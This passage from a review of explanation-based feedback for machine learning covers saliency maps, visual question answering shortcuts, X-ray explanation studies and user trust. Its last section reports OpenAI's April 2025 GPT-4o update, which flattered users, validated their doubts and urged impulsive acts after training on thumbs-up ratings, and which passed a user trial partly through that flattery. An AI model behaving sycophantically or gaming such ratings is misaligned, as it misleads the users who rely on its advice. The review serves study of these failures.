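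An earlier study, *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (Henderson, Clevert and Montanari, 2021), surveyed 15 medicinal chemists at the drug company Bayer. The 24 questions covered solubility, melting point and logD, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. For each molecule, the chemists could choose one of four maps or say that none was convincing.

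Two of the maps came from a network trained to favor fewer and more distinct internal features. Chemists chose both more often than expected by chance. They did not choose maps from the ordinary network significantly more or less often than the "random" maps, which showed a randomly selected internal feature of the modified network. However, the modified network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one on all ten properties the researchers measured.

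Neither group of chemists corrected a network. *MolProphecy*, by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, used a stand-in for chemists' knowledge and left closer interaction with chemists to future work. Surveys like these are still informative about feedback, because a mask for XIGL should reflect what matters in chemistry, whatever the network currently relies on. They suggest that experts' masks would often conflict. The Bayer chemists agreed most about logD, but even then the most popular type of map typically received only seven votes. They disagreed more about solubility and most about melting point, so a network trained on one chemist's masks might learn to ignore atoms that a colleague considers essential.

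## Multimodal inputs: explaining models that combine text, images and other data

"Multimodal" means involving several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. A multimodal model can, for example, combine an X-ray with a note about the patient, as doctors usually do. A "multimodal explanation" can mean either an explanation of a model that has several kinds of input or an explanation that comes in several forms, whatever the model's input.

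*Explanation as a process* (Finzel, Tafler and colleagues, 2021) explains a model in both words and pictures, although the model's only input was a set of facts about living things. The model learned when one living thing "tracks down" another, such as when the first is a herbivore and the second is a plant. A user can ask for the general rule, ask why it applies to Bobby the rabbit and a dandelion, and keep asking for reasons until the system reaches a basic fact, and can then ask for a picture.

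### How much each input contributed

When a model has several kinds of input, people may want to know how much each one contributed and how they worked together. *Toward Explainability in Multimodal Recommendation* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that recommend products, films or songs, treats these as separate questions. To see why, suppose two models each estimate the probability of pneumonia from an X-ray and a doctor's note, and an engineer tries removing each input.

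| Input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| X-ray only | 60% | 10% |
| Note only | 60% | 10% |
| Both | 65% | 90% |

If the engineer removes the X-ray from model A, the estimate falls by only five points, so the X-ray seems almost irrelevant. But if she starts with neither input and adds the X-ray, the estimate rises by 50 points. Shapley values, a common way of dividing credit, average the two results and give each input 27.5 points. In model B, they give each input 40 points, even though neither has any effect alone.

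To see how the inputs work together, she can calculate

$$\text{interaction} = p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{X-ray}} - p_{\text{note}} + p_{\text{neither}}.$$

This is −45 points for model A, whose inputs mostly duplicate each other, and +80 for model B, which needs both. Liang and colleagues describe a more detailed method that distinguishes information found only in the image, only in the text, in both, or only when the two are combined.

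### Training a model to use the right part of the image

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, but the question alone often suggests an answer. If the bananas in the training data are nearly always yellow, a model can learn to answer "What color are the bananas?" without using the image. Researchers call this text-based shortcut a language prior.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to remove this shortcut by training a network to rely on the parts of the image that people use. They took maps of human attention from an earlier study, in which people saw a question and a blurred image and sharpened parts of the image until they could answer. The maps covered 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset.

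HINT gives every region of the image two scores. The human score depends on how much of people's attention fell inside the region. The network's score, α, is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. The two scores have different scales, so HINT compares only their rankings:

$$L = \sum_{(r',r)\in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

Here *S* contains every pair of regions that the network ranks in the opposite order to people, and $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers. Suppose people rank the bananas first, the table second and the wall third, while the network gives them scores of 1, 3 and 2. The network scores the bananas below both other regions, so the first term is |3 − 1| + |2 − 1| = 3. The table and the wall are in the right order, so that pair adds nothing.

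The main test used VQA-CP, a dataset in which the common answers differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to "What sport...?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP, and from 62.9% to 63.4% on the standard version of the dataset.

The researchers also tried training the network's attention weights, which determine how much of each region's information it passes on, to match human attention, but this did not help on VQA-CP. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the output had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the attention weights and 0.48 with the gradients. The weak correlation for attention weights is a reason for caution about the many recommendation systems in Liang and colleagues' survey that present these weights as each input's contribution.

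After training with HINT, the rank correlation between the network's scores and human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18, which is still weak. In a separate test on image captions, people judged the HINT model more reasonable in 49.9% of comparisons and the original in 33.1%.

### The same gains from irrelevant regions

Most of HINT's improvement on VQA-CP came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%. Accuracy rose by only three points on open questions, such as those about colours, and fell slightly on questions about numbers. This is a little surprising if the network had learned to use the image better.

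Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether it had. They trained networks with HINT and a similar method called SCR, but replaced the human scores with misleading ones. In one version they reversed the scores, so that the regions people had ignored counted as most important. In others they used random scores, either fixed throughout training or changed on every pass through the data. The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs.

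| Regions marked as important | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The network scored 40.1% without either method, so irrelevant and random regions helped as much as relevant ones. Friedrich and colleagues later used meaningless masks as the same kind of control on images of clothes.

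Shrestha and colleagues think the extra penalty made the networks forget the common answers in the training data. Forgetting them helps on the VQA-CP test because different answers are common there. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%, which fits this explanation. The researchers then tried a penalty that ignored the image regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, about as good as HINT or SCR.

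Networks trained with relevant regions were better at finding the right regions to rely on than those trained with irrelevant or random ones. Even so, the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers. As with the brain scans, better localization was not good evidence of why performance had changed.

Accuracy also fell on the standard dataset, from 64.4% to 61.3% for HINT with relevant regions, which seems to contradict the original result. This may be because Selvaraju and colleagues continued training on the whole dataset, while Shrestha and colleagues used only the examples with human scores.

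Human attention may still be useful for training despite the re-analysis. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that researchers usually assume the relevant object is present in the features that the network receives, but it often isn't. If the software that divides up the image misses the bananas, no penalty can make the network rely on them. When they corrected for this, methods that train on human attention could be much more effective.

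### Newer vision-language models

Both experiments used small networks trained for a single task. Researchers have since turned to vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images and can handle many tasks. The shortcut persists in these models, and *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) calls excessive reliance on language priors one of their most prominent limitations.

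*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested eleven vision-language models on 540 images, with four versions of the question for each image. All eleven did worse when the wording gave away less of the answer. On these questions, open models scored 10–16% and proprietary models scored 27–38%. The researchers also withheld the image, which tests more directly whether a model needs it.

Larger models seem less susceptible to misleading expectations from language. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that they can often use the image to override these expectations, while smaller models are more likely to keep the wrong answer.

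Images can also distract a model from relevant text. *MoGround* (2026) used questions whose answer was in either an image or a passage of text, but not both, and then added irrelevant material of the other kind. Some models were distracted more by text and others by images. The less accurately a model used one kind of input on its own, the more easily the other kind distracted it.

Researchers are also trying to fix the problem through training data. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) does this without human attention maps. It measures how much the image helps a model predict each training example and each word, and concentrates training on those where the image helps most.

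Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, trained models on examples in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. They began with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, and used GPT-4o and people to find errors that a shortcut might explain. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to answer that it is raining despite visible sunlight. To test each suspected shortcut, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 shortcuts whose feature lowered at least one model's accuracy by 30 percentage points or more.

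All 15 models tested did worse on the original 124 questions than random guessing, which would score 40.7%. The best model scored 37.9%. GPT-4o's score of 15% is unsurprising, since the researchers had selected the questions from its mistakes. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored 64–85%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the generated images raised its accuracy on shortcuts not seen in training from 35.2% to 78.4%. This is encouraging because nobody had to correct those shortcuts. But the test set contained only about 25 of the original questions, and the model's overall performance fell by 14%. HINT led to a similar drop in the re-analysis. Bananas are usually yellow, so a model that stops using this fact will make more mistakes on ordinary photos, especially unclear ones.

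Like CAIPI, this method relies on new training examples. The people who helped identify the shortcuts were annotators working through a list of errors, not users correcting a system they relied on.

### Words and maps for chest X-rays

Giving an explanation in several forms also raises the question of how each form affects the reader. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) studied this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant examined 80 X-rays with advice from an AI system, such as "pneumonia", and judged whether the condition was definitely, maybe or not present. The advice was correct 70% of the time.

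Everyone worked under four conditions, with 20 X-rays in each:

- advice without an explanation
- advice with a saliency map
- advice with a written explanation
- advice with both a map and a written explanation.

Participants believed that each condition used a different AI model, but the same classifier gave all the advice. Three radiologists had judged whether the advice was right and rated, from 1 to 7, how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation could contain correct observations even when the diagnosis was wrong. Medical correctness is also not the same as faithfulness.

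The four conditions did not differ significantly when averaged over all the X-rays, but differences appeared when correct and incorrect advice were analyzed separately. When the AI was wrong, participants with only written explanations were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who also had a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only a map. If the written explanation still described the X-ray fairly correctly, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had received no explanation.

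The same tendency to agree helped when the AI was right. When the advice was correct but the explanation was poor, participants with written explanations were 6.6 points more accurate than those with maps and 5.7 points more accurate than those with both. The net value of written explanations therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its mistakes are.

The combination of words and a map worked best when correct advice came with a good explanation or wrong advice with a poor one. Participants were then 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation, although the paper gives this difference as 4.3 points elsewhere. When the quality of the explanation did not match that of the advice, the combination and the map alone both tended to make people less accurate than they were with no explanation.

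Participants' preferences did not match these effects well. On average, they ranked written explanations first and maps last, below no explanation. They also thought the same model was 17% less accurate when it came with maps than when it came with written explanations.

The overreliance may stem partly from how the system produced its text. It first predicted a condition and then wrote an explanation based partly on that prediction, so the text would tend to support the diagnosis whether or not the diagnosis was right. The system had also learned to write from radiologists' reports, and radiologists have no reason to mention a hospital's tag. If the classifier had relied on the tag, the text would probably still have described the lungs. A map might at least have highlighted the tag. But Kayser and colleagues did not test a shortcut of this kind or measure whether either form of explanation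 was faithful.

The study was well designed, with a preregistered plan and hypotheses. Still, the differences were modest, and several were only just significant before correction for multiple comparisons. Participants also worked online, so the results may not carry over to doctors who use the same system every day.

### Turning plots into words

A blind doctor could not use the saliency map. In this case, the doctor's needs largely determine the form of the explanation, and the system doesn't have to infer anything about the doctor's personality or expertise.

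*From Plots to Words* (Keleşoğlu, Sobczak and Domańska, 2026) describes a system that explains forecasts in text, built with users of screen readers in mind. Screen readers read the contents of a screen aloud, but they convey little of what a forecast curve means. The system predicts how many graphics processors the users of a large computing cluster will request, based on the previous 24 measurements. It calculates how much each measurement influenced the forecast and groups the results into recent, medium-term and long-term influences. It also estimates uncertainty from how much the predictions of the model's 100 decision trees differ. A language model then turns this information into an explanation.

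The researchers compared three versions on 30 questions, with another language model, GPT-5.4, as the judge. The first version wrote its answers from the forecast numbers alone and scored 2.69 overall. The second also received a plot and scored 3.29. The third also received the influences and the uncertainty, and it scored 3.56.

Part of the first improvement may come from a larger language model rather than the plot, because the version without the plot used a smaller one. The second improvement came mostly from a rise in "model awareness", from 3.03 to 4.37 out of 5. Explanations score higher on this criterion when they mention the model's features and behaviour, which is the information the third version received. The third version's answers scored slightly lower for helpfulness than the second version's, at 4.33 compared with 4.50.

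More worryingly, the judge found unsupported or unrealistic claims in 90% of the third version's answers, compared with 100% for the first. The true rate could be much lower, because the judge received a description of the computing cluster but, as far as the paper describes, not the forecast itself, so it could not have checked most of the numbers. For the same reason, its high scores are not evidence that the explanations were faithful.

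Errors in the text would be especially hard for a blind reader to catch. In the X-ray study, a map helped people resist a wrong written explanation, but a blind reader has only the words. A second form of explanation that doesn't depend on sight might help. Keleşoğlu and colleagues mention Umwelt, a tool that combines text and charts with sound, and a reader could check whether a forecast rises by listening to the pitch of a tone. They also say that no blind or partially sighted people helped design or test their own system, which they describe as only a foundation for an accessible one.

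### Correcting the reasons for a recommendation

Suppose an online shop recommends a green jacket because "you like green", but the customer has been buying jackets for their cut. Most shops would let her dismiss the jacket, but not correct the reason. Liang and colleagues propose feeding such corrections into later training. They discuss three kinds of signal:

- Comparisons: users choose between different reasons for a recommendation. The system learns to predict their choices and to write reasons that people prefer, much as developers use ratings to train language models.
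- Behaviour: the system observes which recommendations users accept, reject or change, and infers the goals behind those actions.
- Direct corrections: users mark a wrong attribute, irrelevant evidence or an inaccurate description of their preferences, and developers use the marks in later training.

These signals might change different things. Comparisons might change only the explanation, so that the system writes "you like this cut" but still recommends green jackets. Behaviour can change the recommendations, but it is ambiguous, since the customer might reject the jacket because of its price or because she already owns one. A direct correction is the most specific signal and the closest to a feedback mask, but developers would still have to decide whether it should change only her profile or also the model that serves everyone else.

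A shopper is in one respect better placed to give feedback than a radiologist, because she is the main authority on her own taste. Two customers can give opposite corrections without either being wrong. But she still needs a faithful explanation to correct. Liang and colleagues warn that a language model may invent attributes or mention real ones that did not influence the recommendation. If the system chose the jacket because similar customers had bought it, telling it that she doesn't care about green would achieve nothing.

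The survey's proposal is untested. Liang and colleagues report that existing work trains systems on explanations people constructed in advance, or uses automatic scores as rewards. Neither fully captures how real users understand and judge the reasons they are given. For example, the evaluation of MM-Rec-RL, one of the systems they cover, measured how satisfied simulated users were. Simulated readers were unreliable judges of personalised research reports, and they may be even worse at predicting why someone dislikes a product such as a jacket.

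The shop could test whether a real correction had worked by changing the jacket's colour in both the photo and the description, then checking whether the jacket's position in the customer's recommendations still changes. Changing only the photo might not be enough, because the system could still get the colour from the text.

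## What happens when real people give the feedback

In most experiments on images, time series and graphs, researchers generated the corrections from answers they already had. Real users misread explanations, lose patience, disagree with each other and form opinions about a system as they correct it. Researchers studied such users before XIL had a name, mostly with systems that classify text.

### Weights that users can edit

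When someone moves an email to another folder, an ordinary learning system can't determine whether the reason was the topic or the sender, and it may need many more examples to learn which. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) proposes that the system explain each prediction and let the user explain the correction back, and presents a prototype called EluciDebug.

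It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. With two folders, work and personal, the odds that an email belongs in the first are

$$\frac{P(\text{work}\mid\text{email})}{P(\text{personal}\mid\text{email})} = \frac{P(\text{work})}{P(\text{personal})}\times\prod_{w}\frac{P(w\mid\text{work})}{P(w\mid\text{personal})},$$

where the product runs over the words *w* in the email. Suppose both folders are equally full and an email contains two informative words. "Invoice" is 20 times as common in work emails, and "dinner" is ten times as common in personal ones. The odds are 20 × 1/10 = 2, so the email goes to work. If the user thinks "invoice" deserves less weight and lowers its ratio to 5, the odds fall to 0.5 and the email goes to personal. The change also applies to every future email, without any retraining.

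EluciDebug shows the importance of words as a bar chart, and users adjust the bars to change the classifier's parameters. Its developers wanted explanations to be truthful and complete without overwhelming people. They also wanted users to be able to undo a correction and see its effects as they worked.

In the evaluation, participants who used EluciDebug understood the learning system 52% better than those who used a traditional one and, at best, corrected its mistakes twice as efficiently. The two groups differed in what they saw and in what they could change, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from the explanations and how much from the controls.

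*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), adds that the participants were fewer than 100 people with no background in machine learning, who took part in person. The survey covers 15 studies that used people's responses to explanations to repair a language-processing model. Ten of the studies used real people, four simulated them, and one did not report which. In one of the ten, from 2016, online workers looked at LIME explanations for ten predictions and picked out words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. They repeated this three times, and the classifier did better on new kinds of text after every round.

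All 15 studies used English, and most involved sorting texts into categories, where a non-expert can easily judge whether a word is relevant. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen such systems widely deployed.

### What people want to correct

Most of these systems accepted only the kinds of correction their designers had chosen in advance. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) instead asked people to comment freely. In active learning, the model selects examples for people to label, as in the Select step of XIL. The model in this study predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year.

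The researchers recruited 36 online workers and divided them into three groups of 12. The first group saw only a person's profile, the second also saw the model's prediction, and the third also saw a bar chart of the five features that most influenced the prediction. Each participant labeled 20 profiles for a model that had barely begun training and 20 for one further along. The third group could also rate and comment on each explanation.

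In 480 trials, that group wrote 258 comments. About 45% were too thin to use, often because they only expressed agreement or disagreement. The other 142 covered a wide range of requests:

| What people commented on | Comments |
|---|---|
| Giving a feature more or less weight | 81 |
| Removing a feature, reversing its effect or adding one | 28 |
| Ranking or comparing several features | 12 |
| Combining features (working hours matter less in farming, for example) | 10 |
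| How the features add up to a decision | 6 |
| Changes in the explanations over time | 5 |

Existing algorithms could use little of this feedback. CAIPI accepts only corrections that mark a feature as irrelevant, and at most 28 of the comments did that. Methods for text mostly collected feedback on whether a word should count at all, not how much.

EluciDebug could accept a new weight, but people rarely gave one. They wrote that marital status should count "somewhat less", and someone has to turn that into a number. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) changed a word's weight by 20% whenever a user objected. This worked well, although nobody knows whether 20% is the best choice. A 2021 system by Yao and colleagues handles combinations of features by letting people write out their reasoning, for example that a certain word is hateful when it directly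 follows another. But writing such rules takes more expertise.

The comments were also incomplete. People who commented on weights typically mentioned only one feature, usually the one that surprised them most. A partial correction is still useful with the original right-reason loss, but it could do harm with XIGL, the method for graphs, because the network would learn to ignore every relevant node that the expert forgot to mark.

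Ghai and colleagues suggest sliders for weights and lists that people can reorder to encourage more precise feedback. They also think a rough correction is acceptable if people can quickly see its effect and adjust it. They trained the model only on the labels, so they did not test whether the comments would have improved it.

### Explanations that mislead the person correcting them

Some comments were based on a misunderstanding. One participant complained that all the information pointed to a high income even though the model predicted a low one. But most people earn less than $80,000, so the model's starting estimate strongly favored a low income. The chart showed this as a separate bar, which the participant apparently missed or didn't understand.

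Explanations also seemed to affect the labels people gave. Before the main task, everyone practised on 20 profiles. Compared with seeing only the prediction, seeing an explanation made people who had done well in practice more accurate and people who had done badly less accurate. Those who had done badly also became more likely to agree with the model when it was wrong. The finding needs a larger study, because each condition had only 12 people, or about six in each half when split by ability.

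XIL depends on people noticing when a model is right for the wrong reason. Ghai and colleagues suspect that people are less inclined to accept a prediction and reject its explanation than to reject a prediction and accept its explanation. Participants tended to rate an explanation slightly higher when they wrongly rejected the prediction than when they rightly rejected it, as if the explanation had partly persuaded them, though this difference was not significant at the 5% level. When they agreed with a prediction, their ratings did not indicate whether it was correct. Similarly, a radiologist who sees a correct prediction of "pneumonia" may not look closely enough at the map to notice the tag. However, the income data contained no planted shortcut, so the study did not measure how often people would miss one.

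Selecting the profiles with the least certain predictions made matters worse, because these became harder to label as the model learned. Participants labeled 62–67% of the profiles correctly for the early model but only 54–59% for the mature one (guessing would give about 50%). Twenty labels improved the early model's accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the mature model's. The explanations made no significant difference to either.

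Ghai and colleagues propose either asking people for their own judgement before showing them the model's explanation, or showing them only part of the explanation. They also want models to choose examples partly by how easy the explanation is to judge and how much the model would learn from a correction.

### Effort

Explanations take time to read, and the participants who least enjoyed mental effort were less satisfied when they were shown them. But Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that people dislike constantly answering questions about labels, and that they want to give richer feedback once they have seen explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues found that people were most frustrated when they were shown explanations but couldn't respond to them.

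The usual approach is to start with a simple explanation and provide more detail on request. This may also improve the corrections people give. The survey cites an experiment in which showing people all of a model's internal workings made them worse at spotting its flaws, probably because there was too much to take in.

Developers can also save effort by asking for feedback on fewer examples. But none of the 15 studies measured the efficiency of the whole process of generating explanations, collecting feedback and updating the model. A method that needs only 50 masks can still be slow if each mask takes an expert ten minutes and each round of retraining takes a day.

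### When people disagree

Participants in the income study differed greatly in which features they criticised. Some were surprised that the model gave women a lower chance of a high income. Their objection might be that the pattern is false, which census data could settle, or that using it is unfair even if it is true. A model that stopped using gender might predict incomes slightly less accurately and still be better for some purposes.

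Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list conflicting feedback as an open problem. They recommend relying on collective rather than individual feedback and letting people check and change their corrections before the system applies them. Ghai and colleagues similarly suggest comparing the input of several people.

This should work well for random mistakes, which did little harm in the RioT experiments, but a vote does not remove a misconception that most people share. Voting also works badly for differences of principle. If half the users think a model should ignore gender and the other half think it should not, halving the weight would satisfy neither group. Someone with the authority to decide has to choose a rule, and the system should record whose rule it is.

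Even sensible corrections can conflict. Both papers cite work on "local decision pitfalls", in which fixing individual predictions makes the model worse overall. Testing every update on separate examples would catch many of these failures, as long as those examples don't contain the same shortcut as the training data.

### Whether early errors affect later corrections

Someone correcting a long series of explanations might also judge the later ones by the earlier ones. Nourani and colleagues found in 2021 that people who saw an AI system perform well at first relied on it too much and made more mistakes. If this also happens in XIL, the order in which a system chooses its examples could distort the feedback.

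Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, considered the question unsettled because participants in the 2021 study chose what to inspect and could not correct anything. One of the researchers, Stefano Teso, helped to create CAIPI. They ran two experiments in which a total of 713 people looked at blurred photos of faces. A box on each photo supposedly showed what had led an AI model to detect a face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. There was no real model, so the researchers could control exactly when the boxes were wrong.

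In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 photos in a single session. Overall, 60% of the boxes were correct for everyone, but the share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed the same for a third. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 photos each. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. The researchers then pretended to update the model, and everyone saw the same second session, with 60% correct.

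Order made little difference to the corrections. Participants' boxes covered an average of 75–76% of the face in all three groups of the first experiment, and 78% in all three groups in the second session of the second experiment. Small differences in how well people handled correct and incorrect boxes followed no consistent pattern.

The timing of errors had a clearer effect on agreement with the model, but only for wrong boxes on difficult photos in the first experiment. Among people who saw most of the errors early, their own boxes overlapped 19% of the model's, compared with 24% in the other groups. Seeing errors early made people slightly less willing to follow the model when they were unsure. Ratings of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment.

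With so many participants, these results are good evidence that order does not matter much for a task like this one. However, almost everyone can recognise a face, and there is only one right place for the box. A radiologist deciding whether a classifier should rely on a chest drain has much more room for doubt, and the one effect appeared where there was doubt. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. Testing this would require a comparison group that did not hear about the update.

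### Trust after giving feedback

Correcting a system could make people trust it more, because they have some control, or less, because they spend so much time on its errors. In 2020, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan found that people who corrected a face detection system trusted it less and underestimated its accuracy, whether or not the system improved. But in the same year, Smith-Renner and colleagues found that explanations of a poor model reduced people's trust, and that the chance to give feedback restored it.

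Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, try to explain the conflict by arguing that feedback reduces trust when users correct obvious errors, but not when they give their own opinions. They support this with three experiments that simulated updates and kept the system's accuracy at 80%.

In the first, 107 people reviewed 90 images. Some only indicated whether the system had correctly detected faces, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew new ones. Half the participants believed that the system was learning from their feedback. The abstract reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but neither differed significantly between people who corrected the boxes and people who did not. The only significant difference was that people who corrected boxes thought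 the system had changed more for the worse, and even this was borderline. Two of the four groups came from the 2020 study, so the experiment is not an independent replication.

The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used passages from history and computer science textbooks. The system named the subject and listed the five words that had contributed most to its choice. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the subject and rated the words, and a third also chose better words. Again, feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

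The case for subjectivity is therefore weak. On trust, the researchers compare one non-significant result with two others. The tasks also differed in more than subjectivity. For example, Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that the words partly explained the system's decision, while the boxes were closer to the decision itself. A better test would give everyone the same passages and ask some people to mark words by a strict rule and others to mark the words they personally found most telling.

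A stronger finding is that people thought the face detector got worse over three rounds and the text classifier got better, although the accuracy of both stayed at 80%. This happened regardless of what kind of feedback they gave, so the feedback was probably not the cause. People may remember obvious errors more easily, and a list of plausible words may gradually increase their trust. Either way, a developer cannot rely on users' impressions to tell whether a model has improved.

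Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest protecting trust by collecting feedback from developers and experts instead of end users, or by inferring it from users' behaviour. They also suggest surveying users separately, without telling them that the explanations come from the system they use. Such a survey would preserve trust by hiding the system's faults from users, and it conflicts with the principle that users should know what their feedback does.

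Ideally, trust would follow accuracy, and the income study gives some hope of this. Participants who saw explanations trusted the early model less than the more accurate mature one (2.42 compared with 2.99 on a five-point scale). Without explanations, trust did not rise in this way.

### Whether users can tell that their feedback helped

In the face detection experiment, participants who believed the system was updating rated the statement that it correctly used their feedback 4.71 out of 7 on average, even though it had used none of it. When a real system does use feedback, people may be just as ready to assume that it has improved.

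Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates* with a simple game. An agent moves around a board, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. It gains 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and loses 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step. After watching the agent play, participants went through its moves and replaced those they disagreed with. The system then proposed whichever of its ready-made agents best matched all the corrections so far. This happened five times, and the researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse.

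The final analysis included 280 people in four groups. One group only heard that the agent had been updated and automatically received the new version. The other three watched the old and new agents side by side and chose between them. One of these groups saw the agents on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the agents' scores differed most.

Updates often did not improve the agent. In the group that received them automatically, the new agent was better on the corrected board in 74% of cases, but its average performance across 18 boards was better in only 65%.

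People who watched the corrected board judged the agent well on that board but not on the others. When an update made the agent worse on average, they correctly kept the old one only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. People who watched the board where the two agents differed most were right 72.7% of the time. The first group may have judged carefully and still been wrong, because an agent can improve on one board while getting worse on most others.

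Participants nevertheless rated the corrected board higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, giving it 5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.55 for the board with the biggest difference. As in the study of doctors and chest X-rays, people did not always prefer the form of explanation that led to the best decisions.

The researchers' tests compared individual decisions, although each person made several, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels imply. A difference of 30 percentage points is still hard to dismiss. The larger, practical problem is that the system found the board with the biggest difference by using the scoring rule that defined the better agent. A system that already had this rule could work out which agent was better without asking people.

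Solomon and colleagues mention earlier work on showing people where two agents disagree, which does not require a scoring rule. Similarly, after retraining its classifier, a hospital could run the old and new versions on a thousand other X-rays and show the radiologist the ones where the prediction changed. She could then check whether they were mostly tagged images of healthy lungs, or whether the new classifier had also started to miss pneumonia. If the hospital showed her only the X-ray she had marked, she would see only that the map was no longer bright over the tag.

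## User feedback and interpretability findings in the training of language models

The most familiar way to give a language model feedback is to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on its output. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether she should quit her job to sell candles, and it calls the plan brilliant. If she clicks thumbs-down, the developers learn that something was wrong, but not whether it was the advice, the tone or the length. Feedback on the model's reasons would be more specific. If the chatbot could show that it praised the plan because she sounded excited, she could mark her excitement as irrelevant.

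Developers train large language models mostly with feedback on their outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. After learning from large amounts of text, the model trains on examples of ideal responses. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt and training makes those that score well on several reward signals more likely. These signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers can collect all of these ratings without knowing why the model gave the answer.

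### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

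The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer about the candle business scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 in user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and the ratings 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If the weights are equal, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6, and training starts to favour flattery even though neither signal has changed.

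OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment. OpenAI gives no weights and does not compare the model with a version trained without the ratings, so it is hard to tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later account adds that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse, although OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

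OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check partly because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things. If training had taught the model to get good ratings through flattery, the same flattery would have helped it pass. Developers have a similar problem when they test an X-ray classifier on images that contain the same tag as the training images.

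Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if user trials went well. It also promised more weight for hands-on testing and early access for some users. In its first account, it had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose from several default personalities. Choosing a personality might help the candle seller get blunter answers, but it would not correct the default model for everyone else.

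These measures still mostly concern outputs. Nobody appears to have tested whether feedback on the chatbot's reasons would have prevented the problem. It may not have, because people who enjoyed the praise would have had little reason to inspect the explanation behind it. A chatbot trained to please might also give a pleasing explanation, such as that the plan was unusually original.

### Objecting to an explanation in ordinary language

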